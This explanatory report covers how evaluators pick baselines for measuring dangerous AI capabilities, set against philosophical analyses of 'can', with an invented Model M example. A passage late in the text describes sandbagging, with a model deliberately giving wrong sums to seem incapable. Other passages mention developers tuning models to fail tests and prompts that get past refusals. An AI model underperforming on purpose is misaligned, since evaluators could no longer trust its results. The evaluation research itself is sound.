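# Choosing the baseline for what an AI model can do in capability evaluations

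## What a capability evaluation has to fix before it can measure

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into a protected computer network or guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. Most of these models are large language models, which are programs that take in and produce text. Their behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Because developers do not program each ability individually, they do not know what a model can do until they test it, and sometimes they still do not know after testing, as Barnett and Thiergart observe in *Declare and Justify* (2024).

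What a model can do differs from what it tends to do. A model that declines every request for malicious software may still be able to write it. Toby Shevlane and colleagues separated tests of ability from tests of tendency in 2023. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) keeps the distinction and adds that assessors must examine the configured system and its operating conditions as well as the model's performance.

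An evaluation also needs a set procedure for testing the model, as well as a list of questions. Beth Barnes heads METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous capabilities. In AXRP's *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024), a podcast interview, she said that a benchmark is usually just a data set, whereas her group thinks in terms of a protocol. Under this protocol, the testers first work on practice tasks until they have removed trivial causes of failure, and only then measure the model on a separate set of tasks.

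### Who tests, and what a result sets off

Much of the testing takes place inside the companies that build the models, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. OpenAI evaluates its models during research, before internal use and before public release. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass to move from one stage to the next. Governments also test models, and the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has been building an evaluation team since November 2023, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*.

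Outside evaluators depend on the developer for access, and they often get little. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that many can only send the model text and read its replies. UK AISI and Apollo Research, another evaluation group, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evaluators with so little access mostly have to test under conditions the developer has set.

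The results matter because developers have promised to act on them. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's policy or a law requires further safeguards. OpenAI's policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, sets two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open unprecedented new ones. The framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

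In cybersecurity, a model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it can do either of two things. One is to find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human intervention. The other is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a high-level goal. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, High. In September 2026 it released GPT-6 Astra, its first model at Critical, and strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions accordingly. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can do these things "with the right tools and access". Evaluators have to make many decisions about which tools and access to provide before they can measure such capabilities.

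A test score does not turn into such a verdict by itself. The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI on testing Astra, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges in one suite of attacks on real systems, where GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 34. Nothing about the number 86 marks it as Critical. To get from score to threshold, evaluators need a threat model, which is a description of who might cause harm with the model, by what route and with what resources. Barnett and Thiergart lay out the usual sequence:

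1. Evaluators assess the ways in which the model could cause harm.
2. They design tasks that stand in for those harms.
3. They try to get the model to do the tasks.
4. If it can, the developer takes some action, such as withholding the model from release.

This report is about the third step. Barnett and Thiergart point out that the sequence rests on a usually unstated assumption that if the evaluators cannot make the model perform well, it probably lacks the dangerous capability. That inference is only as reliable as the evaluators' attempt to make the model perform well. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that capabilities are broad and depend on context, and that current tests are not yet enough to rule out a given harmful capability.

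### The settings

An evaluator first has to choose which version of a model to test. A commercial product usually includes training that makes the model decline harmful requests, and often separate filters that block dangerous exchanges. Charnock and colleagues warn that testing only the product can hide the model's full capability behind these guardrails. The alternative is a version that the developer has trained or configured not to refuse, often called "helpful-only". Many current models also have a reasoning mode, in which the model writes out long working before it answers, and evaluators have to decide whether to switch it on.

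Researchers often don't report how they set up the model they tested. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited academic papers that evaluate language models and found that only 21.2% of the full texts on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was on or off. They argue that a claim about a model's capabilities is only a claim about a testing configuration if it omits how the testers elicited those capabilities. That seems right, and it matters more for a safety decision than for a journal article.

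Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, and it changes the model's weights. Evaluators can use a small amount to remove refusals, and somewhat more to make a raw model follow instructions and use tools. They can also raise the score directly by training the model on tasks that resemble the test, but here people begin to disagree about whether the training reveals an ability the model already had or gives it a new one.

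A language model on its own only produces text. To attack a network, it needs a program that picks a command out of that text, runs it on a computer, returns the output to the model and repeats the cycle, perhaps for hundreds of steps. This program is called agent software, a scaffold or a harness. In its guidelines on preparing a model for testing, METR (2024) asks for at least room to reason step by step, a command line, and some way to manage tasks too long for the model to take in at once. The choice of program can also lower performance. When METR (2024) ran GPT-4 inside adapted versions of two openly available agent programs, both did noticeably worse than METR's own very simple one.

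Evaluators must also decide how long the model may work and how often it may try. They usually limit the length of an attempt with a token budget, which caps how many tokens (words or pieces of words) the model may read and write. There is no standard budget. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), researchers from UK AISI, Oxford and Harvard gave models ten to a thousand times the default budgets of published benchmarks and let them submit unlimited answers. How much a larger budget helps depends on the task. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), success on Cybench, a set of offensive security tasks, rose with both money spent and tokens used, but on the defensive tasks of BOTS v1, runs that spent more did not necessarily do better.

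The last setting is the effort people put into improving all the others by rewriting prompts, reading records of failed runs, repairing the tools and training again. It is the hardest to state because, unlike a token budget, it can't be captured by a number alone. A week of a skilled engineer's attention isn't equivalent to a week of a novice's, and the score doesn't reflect who did the work or for how long. For scale, METR designed its protocol for testing autonomous capabilities so that a small team could complete it in around a month on a few million dollars.

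### Elicitation and the elicitation gap

Evaluators call this work elicitation, which means drawing out a model's best performance on a task with prompts, tools, computation or fine-tuning. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists common techniques, including prompting the model to break a task into parts, generating several answers and keeping the best, and having several copies of the model criticise each other's work. It cites research in which such methods improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation would have. It also calls elicitation "part science, part craft", which suggests that one team's result may not carry over well to another's.

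METR gives three reasons not to simply test the model as it stands. First, someone may modify it later if the developer publishes the weights, a thief steals them or an employee has access to them. Second, even if nobody outside the developer can access the weights, many users will try many approaches, and it is hard to predict what clever prompting might achieve. Third, a developer could adjust a model to fail the particular tasks in the test while keeping most of the relevant ability, and active elicitation makes this harder.

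The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance an evaluation obtained and what better elicitation would obtain. Evaluators cannot calculate it from their own results, because nobody has yet produced the better score. They can get some idea of its size by checking how much better elicitation improved past results. METR did this with GPT-4, using 195 moderately easy tasks in programming, system administration, research and similar work, with a budget of 500,000 tokens per task. The model solved 5% of the tasks before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions. The June 2023 release solved 30% in the same simple agent software. METR then raised this to 38% by adding tools, changing the prompts and training a second model to pick the best of eight candidate actions at every step.

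The first jump was about as large as the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best agent. The second was not statistically significant, and METR took it as tentative evidence that large further gains are hard to get once a developer has competently trained a model for this sort of work. These numbers come from models more than three years old and should not be applied to current ones. The first jump may also be too large, because METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model and chose tasks partly because it expected them to show differences between these agents. Still, a tester who had only the raw GPT-4 and a plain prompt would have accurately reported 5%.

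### What "baseline" means here

A score needs to come with its conditions. When someone claims that "the model can do X", the baseline is the set of conditions under which the claim is meant to hold: model version, training access, tools, computation and effort.

The word "baseline" has several other uses in this field, sometimes within a single document. In an experiment, it is often the control group, the people or runs that did not get the treatment. In METR's guidelines, it refers to human attempts at the same tasks, to starter agents that a laboratory can improve on, and to checking the whole procedure on a reference model. Barnett and Thiergart use "human baseline" to mean human performance as a point of comparison. These are all things to compare a result with. In this report, a baseline is part of the result, and a score without one is incomplete, just as a boiling point is incomplete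 without the pressure.

### An invented example: Model M

The following case and its numbers are invented. A developer has finished training a model, M, and wants to know whether it has crossed a threshold for cyber capability. The evaluators have 40 network-intrusion tasks. The developer's policy sets the threshold at 20 solved tasks, beyond which M needs stronger safeguards before release. The evaluators test M under four baselines.

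| Baseline | Tasks solved, of 40 | Against the threshold of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| The product as sold | 2 | Below |
| Refusal-free version, simple agent software, 1 million tokens | 12 | Below |
| Refusal-free version, better agent software, 20 million tokens, five attempts per task | 18 | Below |
| As in the row above, plus fine-tuning on similar tasks | 23 | Above |

With five attempts, a task counts as solved if any one of them succeeds.

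All four rows start from the same training run, though the refusal-free and fine-tuned versions have had some further training. The verdict changes only at the final setting. A team without permission to fine-tune would have stopped at 18 and truthfully reported that M stayed below the threshold in the strongest test they could run.

Between the table's results of 12 and 18 tasks, the evaluators changed the agent software, the token budget and the number of attempts, so we can't tell from these runs which change led to the six extra tasks. That could matter a lot if the attacker they have in mind can download good agent software but can't pay for 20 million tokens per attempt.

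None of the four numbers is clearly the right measure of what M can do. The version that solved 23 tasks, the highest score, had practised on similar tasks, and no customer can buy it. The score of 2 describes what people will actually get, at least until somebody finds a way round the refusals or steals the weights. There is also no reason to think 23 is the limit, since another month of work or a larger budget might raise it to 27.

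## What it means to say that a model can do something

Suppose two teams test Model M, the invented model from the previous section. One uses the refusal-free version with good agent software and reports that M can't solve 20 of the 40 intrusion tasks. The other uses the same setup but also fine-tunes the model, and reports that M can solve those 20 tasks. Neither team made a mistake in its testing, and whether they disagree depends on what "can" means. Philosophers and linguists were working on that question decades before it mattered for language models.

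### The facts behind a "can"

In *The Paradoxes of Time Travel*, the philosopher David Lewis (1976) argued that to say something can happen is to say that it is "compossible" with certain facts, meaning that it and those facts could all hold together. Context determines which facts count, though sometimes not clearly. An ape can't speak Finnish, because its larynx and nervous system rule it out. Lewis's did not, so relative to those facts he could speak Finnish. But he had never learnt it, and for someone who needed an interpreter that fact would also count, so relative to the larger set of facts he couldn't. Replacing "can" with "able", "capacity", "power" or "capability" doesn't help, because their meanings shift with context in the same way.

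Lewis needed this for a puzzle about Tim, who travels back to 1920 and lies in wait the following year to shoot his grandfather. Tim can do it, since he has a fine rifle, plenty of practice and a clear line of fire, but he also can't, because his grandfather lived until 1957. Lewis thought both claims were true, relative to different facts, and that the only mistake was to switch between them. He added that Tim must fail for some ordinary reason, such as a distracting noise, and that this failure doesn't show he was unable to shoot, since people often fail at things they are able to do.

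The linguist Angelika Kratzer made the dependence on facts part of the meaning of the word. Kratzer (1977), in *What 'must' and 'can' must and can mean*, defined "must" through logical consequence and "can" through compatibility. If A is the set of facts that context supplies, then:

- "It must be that p" is true in view of A when p follows from A.
- "It can be that p" is true in view of A when p is compatible with A.

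Speakers usually leave A unstated, but they can state it, as in the example "In view of the present state of his nose, John must sneeze" from course notes by Menéndez-Benito (2007). The opening phrase adds information, which suggests that "must" has a single meaning that is incomplete without A, and that context normally supplies A. Lewis preferred to call "can" equivocal. The difference matters little to an evaluator, because on either view a claim that M can do X is incomplete until someone says in view of what.

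For a language model, the gap might be filled in any of these ways:

| In view of | "M can do X" means | "M can't do X" means |
|---|---|---|
| M's design, before training | Some possible weights would make a model of this design do X | No weights would |
| M's weights | Some prompt, tools and budget would get X out of these weights | No prompt, tools or budget would |
| M's weights and tools | Some prompt and budget would get X out of M with these tools | No prompt or budget would |
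| M's weights, tools, prompt and budget | X is among the things this exact set-up could produce | This set-up could not produce X |

M's design plays roughly the role of a larynx, and its weights are roughly what it has learnt. Moving down the table adds facts that X must be compatible with, so "can" becomes harder to establish and "can't" becomes easier. If only the weights are fixed, "M can't do X" covers every prompt, tool and budget that anyone might try, and no evaluator can test all of those. If the prompt, tools and budget are fixed too, the claim is much easier to check, but it is little evidence of what M could do for an attacker who has better ones.

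This ordering doesn't apply to a comparison between two baselines. An evaluator who replaces a budget of 1 million tokens with one of 20 million has changed a fact rather than added one, so she can't tell by logic alone whether the score will rise.

A useful baseline also leaves some facts open. Lewis accused fatalists of slipping facts about what will happen into the set held fixed, so that nobody can do anything except what they actually do. An evaluator could make the same mistake with the random numbers that a language model usually uses to pick its next token. If we hold those numbers fixed along with everything else, then, hardware quirks aside, M can produce only the output it did produce, and every failure counts as an inability.

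Compatibility with the relevant facts is also too weak a test of ability. Garrett (2026), in *Concluding Notes on "The Paradoxes of Time Travel"*, takes "compossible" to mean logically compatible, and uses Lewis's own example to object that never having learnt Finnish is logically compatible with speaking it. Lewis could reply that the relevant facts include the laws of nature. That may be enough to explain why an ape can't speak Finnish. But no law of nature prevents a man who never learnt Finnish from making the right noises by luck, and a man who did so still couldn't speak Finnish.

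### Skill, luck and single occasions

Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016), in *Agentive Modals*, make a similar objection using a game of darts. Susie, a small child who hardly ever hits the board, says she can hit the bullseye on this throw. Her hitting it is compatible with everything about her and the room, yet we wouldn't accept her claim. Restricting the possibilities to normal ones doesn't solve the problem. It would be at least as odd for a small child to say "The world is everything that is the case", but Susie speaks English and plainly can say it. She would say the sentence if she tried, whereas nobody can be confident that she would hit the bullseye if she tried, so ability seems to involve something close to a guarantee of success on trying.

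Susie's claim is about what she can do on one throw, which philosophers call a specific ability. A general (or "generic") ability, such as being able to touch your nose with your tongue, isn't tied to a time. Mandelkern and colleagues propose that someone has a general ability if they have the specific one in a large enough share of normal situations. Capability thresholds are about general abilities, but each test run shows only what happened on one occasion. To judge from test runs whether a model meets a threshold, evaluators have to make assumptions about which situations are normal, and these may be very different for a paying customer and a criminal group with its own agent software.

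Cognitive scientists draw a related distinction between competence and performance, which goes back to the linguist Noam Chomsky. Competence is the underlying ability, and performance is what someone does with it in particular circumstances. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, illustrate the distinction with a man named Kevin who can tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. Kevin makes mistakes when he is distracted or the light is poor, but he still has the ability.

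Harding and Sharadin think that people who test models often overlook this. Scores go up when evaluators put worked examples in the prompt, ask for step-by-step reasoning or change how they sample the output. On one set of abstract puzzles, even splitting the text into tokens differently helped. None of these changes alters the model's weights. The natural explanation is that the model already had the competence and the poorer conditions hid it. Elicitation would make little sense without some such idea.

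### From one success to a capability

Harding and Sharadin reach their own account by starting with a bad one and repairing it. Any test of an ability needs a way of generating questions or tasks, which they call queries, and a rule for what counts as success. For Kevin, each query could be a vase, and success would be judging correctly whether it is a forgery. They call everything else about the test situation its background conditions. The naive protocol then runs as follows:

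1. Decide how to test for the ability, and produce one query.
2. Fix a set of background conditions.
3. Run the query through the model.
4. If the model succeeds, it has the ability. If it fails, it lacks it.

One problem with the naive protocol is that a model can succeed by luck. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program, UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every token at random, with all tokens equally likely. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, its chance of producing one particular 20-token answer is 1 in 50,000²⁰, or about 1 in 10⁹⁴. It is therefore possible for UNIFORM to write working attack code, and under the naive protocol that run would count as proof that it can. The solution is to require reliable success over a range of queries. Harding and Sharadin don't say how reliable, and they don't think one figure would suit every case. For some harmful abilities, such as producing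 hate speech, a single success may be enough to worry about.

The other problem is that step 2 fixes only one set of conditions, so Kevin fails if the room is dark. Correcting both problems gives what Harding and Sharadin, following Mandelkern and colleagues, call the orthodox analysis: a model is able to do X if and only if there is some set of background conditions in which it reliably does X across the queries. Harding and Sharadin suggest that most people in machine learning already think this way. On this view, the product's score of only 2 tasks as sold doesn't count against M, so long as M does well in some other set-up.

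But "some set of background conditions" is too broad. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever it is asked, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model correctly outputs 57, but nobody would take this as evidence that it can add. A prompt that contains the answer can do the same for any query. There would then be conditions in which the model reliably produces correct sums, so the orthodox analysis would imply that it can add.

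Coincidental success is also a practical problem. Harding and Sharadin cite research on BERT, a 2018 language model that did well on tests of whether a conclusion follows from given premises. Much of its success came from shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its performance fell when researchers wrote examples on which the shortcuts gave the wrong answer. In another case, researchers testing GPT-4 on cause and effect found that it had largely memorised the test data set.

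Memorised success still matters in a safety evaluation. If M breaks into a test network because its training data included a published walkthrough, it hasn't shown that it can break into unfamiliar networks, but it can break into that one and any real network with the same flaw. Harding and Sharadin allow for this. They would say that Kevin, who could do good work for an auctioneer whose vases he had already memorised, has a specific ability in that setting without the general one.

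### What it is for a model to try

Harding and Sharadin solve the problem of coincidence by defining capability in terms of trying. On their conditional analysis of model abilities, a model has a capability, roughly, if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". In full, a model M is able to do X if and only if there is some set of background conditions in which the following reliably holds across the queries: if the best explanation of M's output is that it was directed at doing X, then M does X.

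"Trying" here is shorthand for that kind of explanation. It doesn't require a will or an intention, and Harding and Sharadin don't mind if readers think it deserves another name. What they want from the explanation is correct predictions about what the model would have done if the input had been different. They turn this into a behavioural test with two conditions:

- If we change the input in a way that matters to X, the output changes.
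- If we change the input in a way that doesn't matter to X, the output stays the same.

A model that is trying to add 23 and 34 should give a different answer if 23 is changed to 24, but the same answer if "What is 23 + 34?" is reworded as "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" A model told to output 57 fails the first condition because it answers 57 whatever the numbers are. A model told to give a random number between 50 and 60 may happen to answer 57, but it fails the second condition because its answer is likely to change when the question is reworded.

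To evaluate a model on this account, testers should first settle on a test for whether the model is trying. They then run many queries under several sets of background conditions, as before, and discard every output that fails the test. If the model reliably succeeds on the remaining queries under at least one set of conditions, it has the ability.

Discarding non-attempts can leave very few outputs to judge, or none if the model refuses every task. Suppose that Model M, in the product as sold, refused 35 of the 40 tasks, attempted 5 and solved 2. Its success rate on the tasks it attempted would be 40%, which is higher than the 30% that the refusal-free version scored on all 40 tasks with simple agent software. This would not show that the product is better at hacking, because five tasks are too few and M may have attempted only the ones that looked harmless, which could also be the easiest.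 Harding and Sharadin warn against judging an ability from a narrow range of attempts, and a report that uses their method should state how many outputs the testers discarded.

They admit that the behavioural test can't separate two abilities that produce the same behaviour in all conditions. The second condition is also hard to apply to tasks such as translation, where nearly any change to the input matters. And behaviour never fully settles which explanation is best, particularly for models this opaque.

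The test also has trouble with deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging. A model might work out every sum correctly and then subtract one. Its answers would change with the numbers but not with the wording, so under the test it would count as trying to add. Because its answers would always be wrong, the testers would conclude that it can't. The full definition handles this case better, since "it is giving the sum minus one" predicts the outputs more accurately than "it is trying to add and failing". But the testers would have to think of that explanation, which is easy for a sum but may not be for a 300-step network intrusion that fails at step 212. Harding and Sharadin suggest that researchers may sometimes have to look inside the model to find out what it is doing.

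Even so, the idea of trying helps to distinguish two kinds of elicitation technique. Some make a model more likely to attempt the task, and others make it more likely to succeed when it does. Harding and Sharadin classify the use of worked examples in a prompt as mostly the first kind, since the examples help to show which task is wanted, and step-by-step reasoning as the second. Prompts that get round refusals also make attempts more likely. An evaluator who knows whether M is failing to attempt the tasks or attempting them badly can better decide what to work on next.

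Harding and Sharadin argue that comparing two models under the same prompt and settings again confuses competence with performance, because the same conditions may hold one model back more than the other. HELM, a framework for testing many models on shared tasks, does not tailor prompts to individual models, because its designers regard prompts as part of how users behave. Harding and Sharadin would instead have testers find the best conditions for each model separately. Their requirement that the model be trying is meant to exclude prompts that simply contain the answers, though they call this a partial answer. Testers still can't know when they have found a model's best conditions, and a team that knows one model well will probably get closer with that one.

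### Where the model ends

All of this assumes we know what belongs to the model and what to its background conditions. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its core function, which takes in a list of tokens and returns a score for every token in the vocabulary. They count everything around that function as background conditions: the program that cuts text into tokens, the method of picking a token from the scores, the developer's standing instructions, the content filters and any tools. Their main reason is that researchers vary these things and still consider themselves to be testing the same model.

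They regard the choice as largely a convention and offer a "fixed point" rule for making it, under which a feature belongs to the model to the extent that evaluators hold it fixed across all evaluations. They add that it seems right to treat a model combined with very complex agent software as a new model. It isn't obvious that their rule supports this, because evaluators can swap complex agent software as easily as simple software, and as long as they do, the software remains a background condition.

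Under this rule, what counts as part of the system also depends on the purpose of the test. Customers can't remove a company's content filter, so it stays fixed in every test of what customers can do, and we may as well count it as part of the system. Someone who has stolen the weights doesn't have the filter. Evaluators can draw the system's boundary in either place if they describe what was part of the system and what wasn't. Evaluators outside the company may struggle to do that, because a commercial product can call on other systems without showing the user.

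Fine-tuning is different because it changes the core function. Harding and Sharadin conclude that it produces a different model. By that standard, the version of M that solved 23 tasks and the product as sold are both different models from the one that solved 18. They still think fine-tuning can provide indirect evidence about the original model. If a very small amount, relative to the original training, is enough to produce the behaviour, the original probably already had the ability.

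### Phobias, masks and finks

An old objection to explaining ability through trying is that someone might succeed if they tried, yet be unable to try. Mandelkern and colleagues discuss the philosopher Keith Lehrer's example of Larry, whose phobia of red candy is so severe that nothing could induce him to take a piece. He might succeed if he tried, but he does not seem able to take one. Someone can also have an ability but try and fail, as when a skilled golfer misses an easy shot. Harding and Sharadin can account for the golfer because they require only reliable success. Larry's case is harder for them, because a developer who trains a model to refuse is aiming for something rather like Larry's phobia.

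Harding and Sharadin consider refusal training so effective that no prompt could get the model to attempt hate speech. We would probably want to say that the model had lost the ability, but it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried, and their account would then count it as able. They could avoid this result by adopting an amendment from Mandelkern and colleagues, which says that a person can do X if there is some "practically available" action such that, if they tried to do that action, they would do X. For a language model, Harding and Sharadin suggest measuring an action's availability by the probability of the outputs that carry it out. A model that never attempts hate speech then lacks the ability, while one that attempts it once in a thousand runs has it available to a slight degree. But those probabilities depend on the prompt and the sampling method, so the amended claim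 still needs a baseline.

Kittle (2023), in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*, argues that the amendment doesn't escape the objection and has two further problems. The amendment risks circularity, because whether an action is available to someone seems to depend on what they are able to do. Mandelkern and colleagues accept that their account might be circular, but reply that they want to clarify the notion of ability, not reduce it to something else. An evaluator can accept that reply more easily than a metaphysician can, because a partly circular account may still be enough to determine what to test.

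Harding and Sharadin give several reasons to think that real refusal training, which is far from perfect, leaves most abilities in place: it changes the weights little compared with earlier training, further fine-tuning easily undoes it, and suitable prompts get around it. The training changes how often the model tries. In philosophers' terms, the ability looks masked, like the fragility of a vase in thick bubble wrap, which is still fragile although it won't break when dropped. Harding and Sharadin apply the idea to a perfect content filter, arguing that the model behind it keeps its general ability but can't exercise it in the product.

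Refusal training is harder to classify as a mask than a filter is, because it is part of the model's weights, and philosophers disagree about whether a mask can be part of the thing whose ability it hides. The dispute matters little to an evaluator, because either way the product's score of 2 reflects refusals more than ability.

A disposition is "finkish" if the conditions for testing it would also add or remove it. In the standard example, described by the philosopher C. B. Martin in 1994, a dead wire is attached to a device that makes it live the instant a conductor touches it. Current would flow if a conductor touched the wire, but the wire isn't live beforehand. A test that retrains the model risks working like Martin's device. If the evaluators fine-tune M on intrusion tasks and it then solves 23, M would indeed succeed if tested this way, but the training may have supplied the ability.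 Making a refusal-free version also involves some retraining, but its aim is to remove a mask, not to teach intrusion. Fine-tuning experiments are needed to find out how much training it takes to cross from one to the other.

### What a user can do with the model

Harding and Sharadin distinguish the claim "M can write malware" from the claim "an inexperienced programmer can write malware using M", and they address only the first. Either can be true without the other. A programmer might assemble working malware from pieces that M could not have put together alone. Or M might be able to do the whole job, but only in response to instructions that the programmer wouldn't know how to give.

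Mandelkern and colleagues give an example of the second situation. Lizzie is in a falling plane, facing a hundred buttons. One turns on the autopilot and the others ignite the fuel, and she doesn't know which is which. If the crew asks whether anyone can turn on the autopilot, she shouldn't answer "I can". Yet a bystander who knows the controls could truthfully say that Lizzie can, because she only has to press the seventh button. Mandelkern and colleagues call the bystander's reading objective and the crew's reading subjective, since the crew's depends on what Lizzie knows.

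Suppose that some odd string of text would get M past its refusals, but nobody has found it. Any user can get M to write malware on the objective reading, but no user can on the subjective one. Both the orthodox analysis and Harding and Sharadin's depend only on whether suitable conditions exist, so both give the objective answer. A developer deciding whether to release M also needs to know how likely people are to find the string. Unlike Lizzie, attackers can usually try more than once, and after one of them posts a working string online, others can use it too.

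A report's wording can imply that a model attempted a task when it did not. Boylan and Schultheis, in *Actuality Entailments and the Conditional Analysis*, note that "Luc was able to lift the suitcase last night" is naturally taken to mean that he did lift it, and they argue that on this reading the sentence presupposes that he tried. "The model was able to solve 18 tasks" therefore fairly describes a test result. "The model was not able to solve the task" is riskier, because readers will assume that the model made a real attempt, when it may have refused or the agent software may have crashed first. It is safer to write that the model did not solve the task and to say whether it tried.

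## Whether any one baseline is the correct one

Model M solved 2, 12, 18 and 23 tasks under four baselines. If "can" always depends on which facts we hold fixed, all four scores may be accurate, but they may not be equally good answers to the question of what M can do. Evaluators could argue for at least six set-ups as the right one.

### Six candidates

The model as released is the obvious baseline, but it is the wrong one for deciding whether a model needs stronger safeguards, which is the question behind a capability threshold. Its advantages are that anyone with an account can repeat the test, evaluators don't have to guess about attackers, and the test resembles actual use, which Harding and Sharadin call ecological validity. However, the set-up varies, because developers revise their filters and standing instructions and users write their own prompts. M's score of 2 with its present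 safeguards switched on is also little evidence of what M would do without them. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, commits its signatories to giving evaluation teams adequate access, including, where appropriate, to the version with the fewest safety measures.

Evaluators could instead use the best set-up the developer has. The developer's engineers know the model better than anyone, so if they can't get M to solve 20 tasks, a less skilled team probably can't either. But "best" means different things at different companies. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises what developers reported about their methods. In cybersecurity tests, OpenAI gave GPT-5 12 attempts per challenge and Google DeepMind gave Gemini 2.5 Pro between 10 and 50. For five other developers,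 including Meta and xAI, the summary lists no elicitation measures. METR would have testers declare that they don't expect another team to improve much on their score, and would ideally have another team try. Even if 18 is an honest best score, it overstates what an ordinary customer could do with M this month, because customers don't have the developer's agent software.

Thresholds exist largely because someone might use a model to cause harm, which is a good reason to test the set-up a plausible attacker could build. In the Future of Life Institute's paraphrase, the European code requires elicitation that matches both the capabilities of potential misuse actors and the model's expected use. Evaluators still have to decide which attacker they mean and what software that attacker will be able to download next year. Harm can also happen without an attacker. A developer that runs M internally,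 with its best software and 20 million tokens per task, needs to know what M could do to the company's own network by accident, and the 12 tasks that a poorly funded attacker could get M to complete would be the wrong figure for that purpose.

Someone choosing between two models may want to test both under identical conditions, so that neither benefits from a more skilful team. But many sets of identical conditions are possible, and they can rank the models differently. Gringras and Salahshoor cite work on mathematical reasoning in which rankings changed with the sampling settings, random seeds, prompt format and even hardware. Suppose that with the simple agent software, M solves 12 intrusion tasks and a rival model, N, solves 14, but with the better software, M solves 18 and N only 15. A security company that tests its clients' networks with the simple software, and doesn't plan to replace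 it, should choose N. The same test would mislead a government that wants to know which model would be more dangerous in a thief's hands.

People also compare models with human experts, and a fair comparison seems to need matched conditions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the people in such studies may get instructions, practice trials and attention checks while the models get only the question. The task itself can also be unfair. METR counts it as a fault in a task if the people who tried it relied on information the agent couldn't get. But it isn't clear what evaluators should match. An expert's working day doesn't convert into a number of tokens, and matching the cost would give a different budget from matching the time. A fair contest also understates the threat, because an attacker has no reason to match conditions and can run a thousand copies of M at once, which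 he can't do with an expert.

The last candidate is the most that any elicitation could obtain. UK AISI comes close to it when it calls for testing models "at the upper limit of their abilities". This baseline is attractive because a failure would settle the matter for everybody, since if no set-up could get M to do 20 tasks, then no customer, thief or engineer could. One problem is that nobody can try every set-up. A more serious one is that we may learn almost nothing about M from this maximum, which is easier to see once the baselines are written down more exactly.

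### Putting baselines in order

Let an elicitation, e, be one complete way of setting up M, including the version, any further training, the prompt, the tools and the token budget. Let s(M, X; e) be M's expected success rate on a set of tasks X under e. A baseline permits some set E of elicitations, and what M can do relative to that baseline is the best result that any of them would give:

C(M, X; E) = the largest value of s(M, X; e) for any e in E

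If E is infinite, there may be no largest value, and C is then the least upper bound. Harding and Sharadin would say that an elicitation that includes fine-tuning tests a different model. Here, E can include or exclude fine-tuning, as it can any other method.

Suppose that every elicitation in E1 is also in E2. Whichever one does best in E1 is then available in E2 as well, so C(M, X; E1) can't be greater than C(M, X; E2). Two things follow for any threshold:

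- If M can reach the threshold under E1, it can reach it under E2.
- If M can't reach the threshold under E2, it can't reach it under E1.

This is true whether or not any baseline is the correct one. Two teams that disagree about which attacker matters can still agree that allowing fine-tuning, without requiring it, doesn't lower C. Similarly, raising a token limit from 1 million to 20 million doesn't lower C, because "up to 20 million tokens" includes "up to 1 million". The same isn't guaranteed for "exactly 1 million" and "exactly 20 million", because neither condition includes the other.

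Many baselines don't nest. If one attacker has excellent agent software and 1 million tokens while another has basic software and 20 million, the inequality doesn't determine which set-up lets M do more. Evaluators who care about both can permit every set-up in either set, and C for the combined set is the larger of the two values. They can therefore test each attacker's set-up separately and take the higher score, without inventing an attacker who has both the good software and the large budget.

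The definition uses one elicitation for the whole of X. If the evaluators can pick the best elicitation separately for each task, the total can rise but not fall. Suppose M solves tasks 1 to 10 with one prompt and tasks 6 to 15 with another. It scores 10 with either prompt, but 15 if the evaluators choose the prompt task by task. The second figure better reflects what M could do for an attacker who has a single network to break into and time to try both prompts.

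### Why measured scores can break the order

Evaluators observe only the score from the best elicitation they found, not C itself, and those scores can rank models in a different order than C would.

One reason is that a larger set takes longer to search. A team with a week might find an excellent prompt for the simple agent software but only a mediocre configuration of the complicated one, and so report a lower score for the baseline that permitted more. Even well-resourced work searches only a small part of the space. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* used very large token budgets but only one kind of agent software, and left out methods such as branching between approaches or using a checker to guide the search. It describes its results as a conservative lower bound. Small shortfalls can also compound. Gringras and Salahshoor calculate that if each of nine settings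 preserved 95% of a model's performance, and their effects were independent, 63% would remain. At 90% each, 39% would remain. They acknowledge that real settings interact, so these figures are only illustrative.

Extra resources can also make a model do worse. METR describes agents that check every step so carefully that they run out of tokens, and agents that become confused when the software summarises earlier work to save space. Tailoring the software too closely to the practice tasks can lower the score on the real ones.

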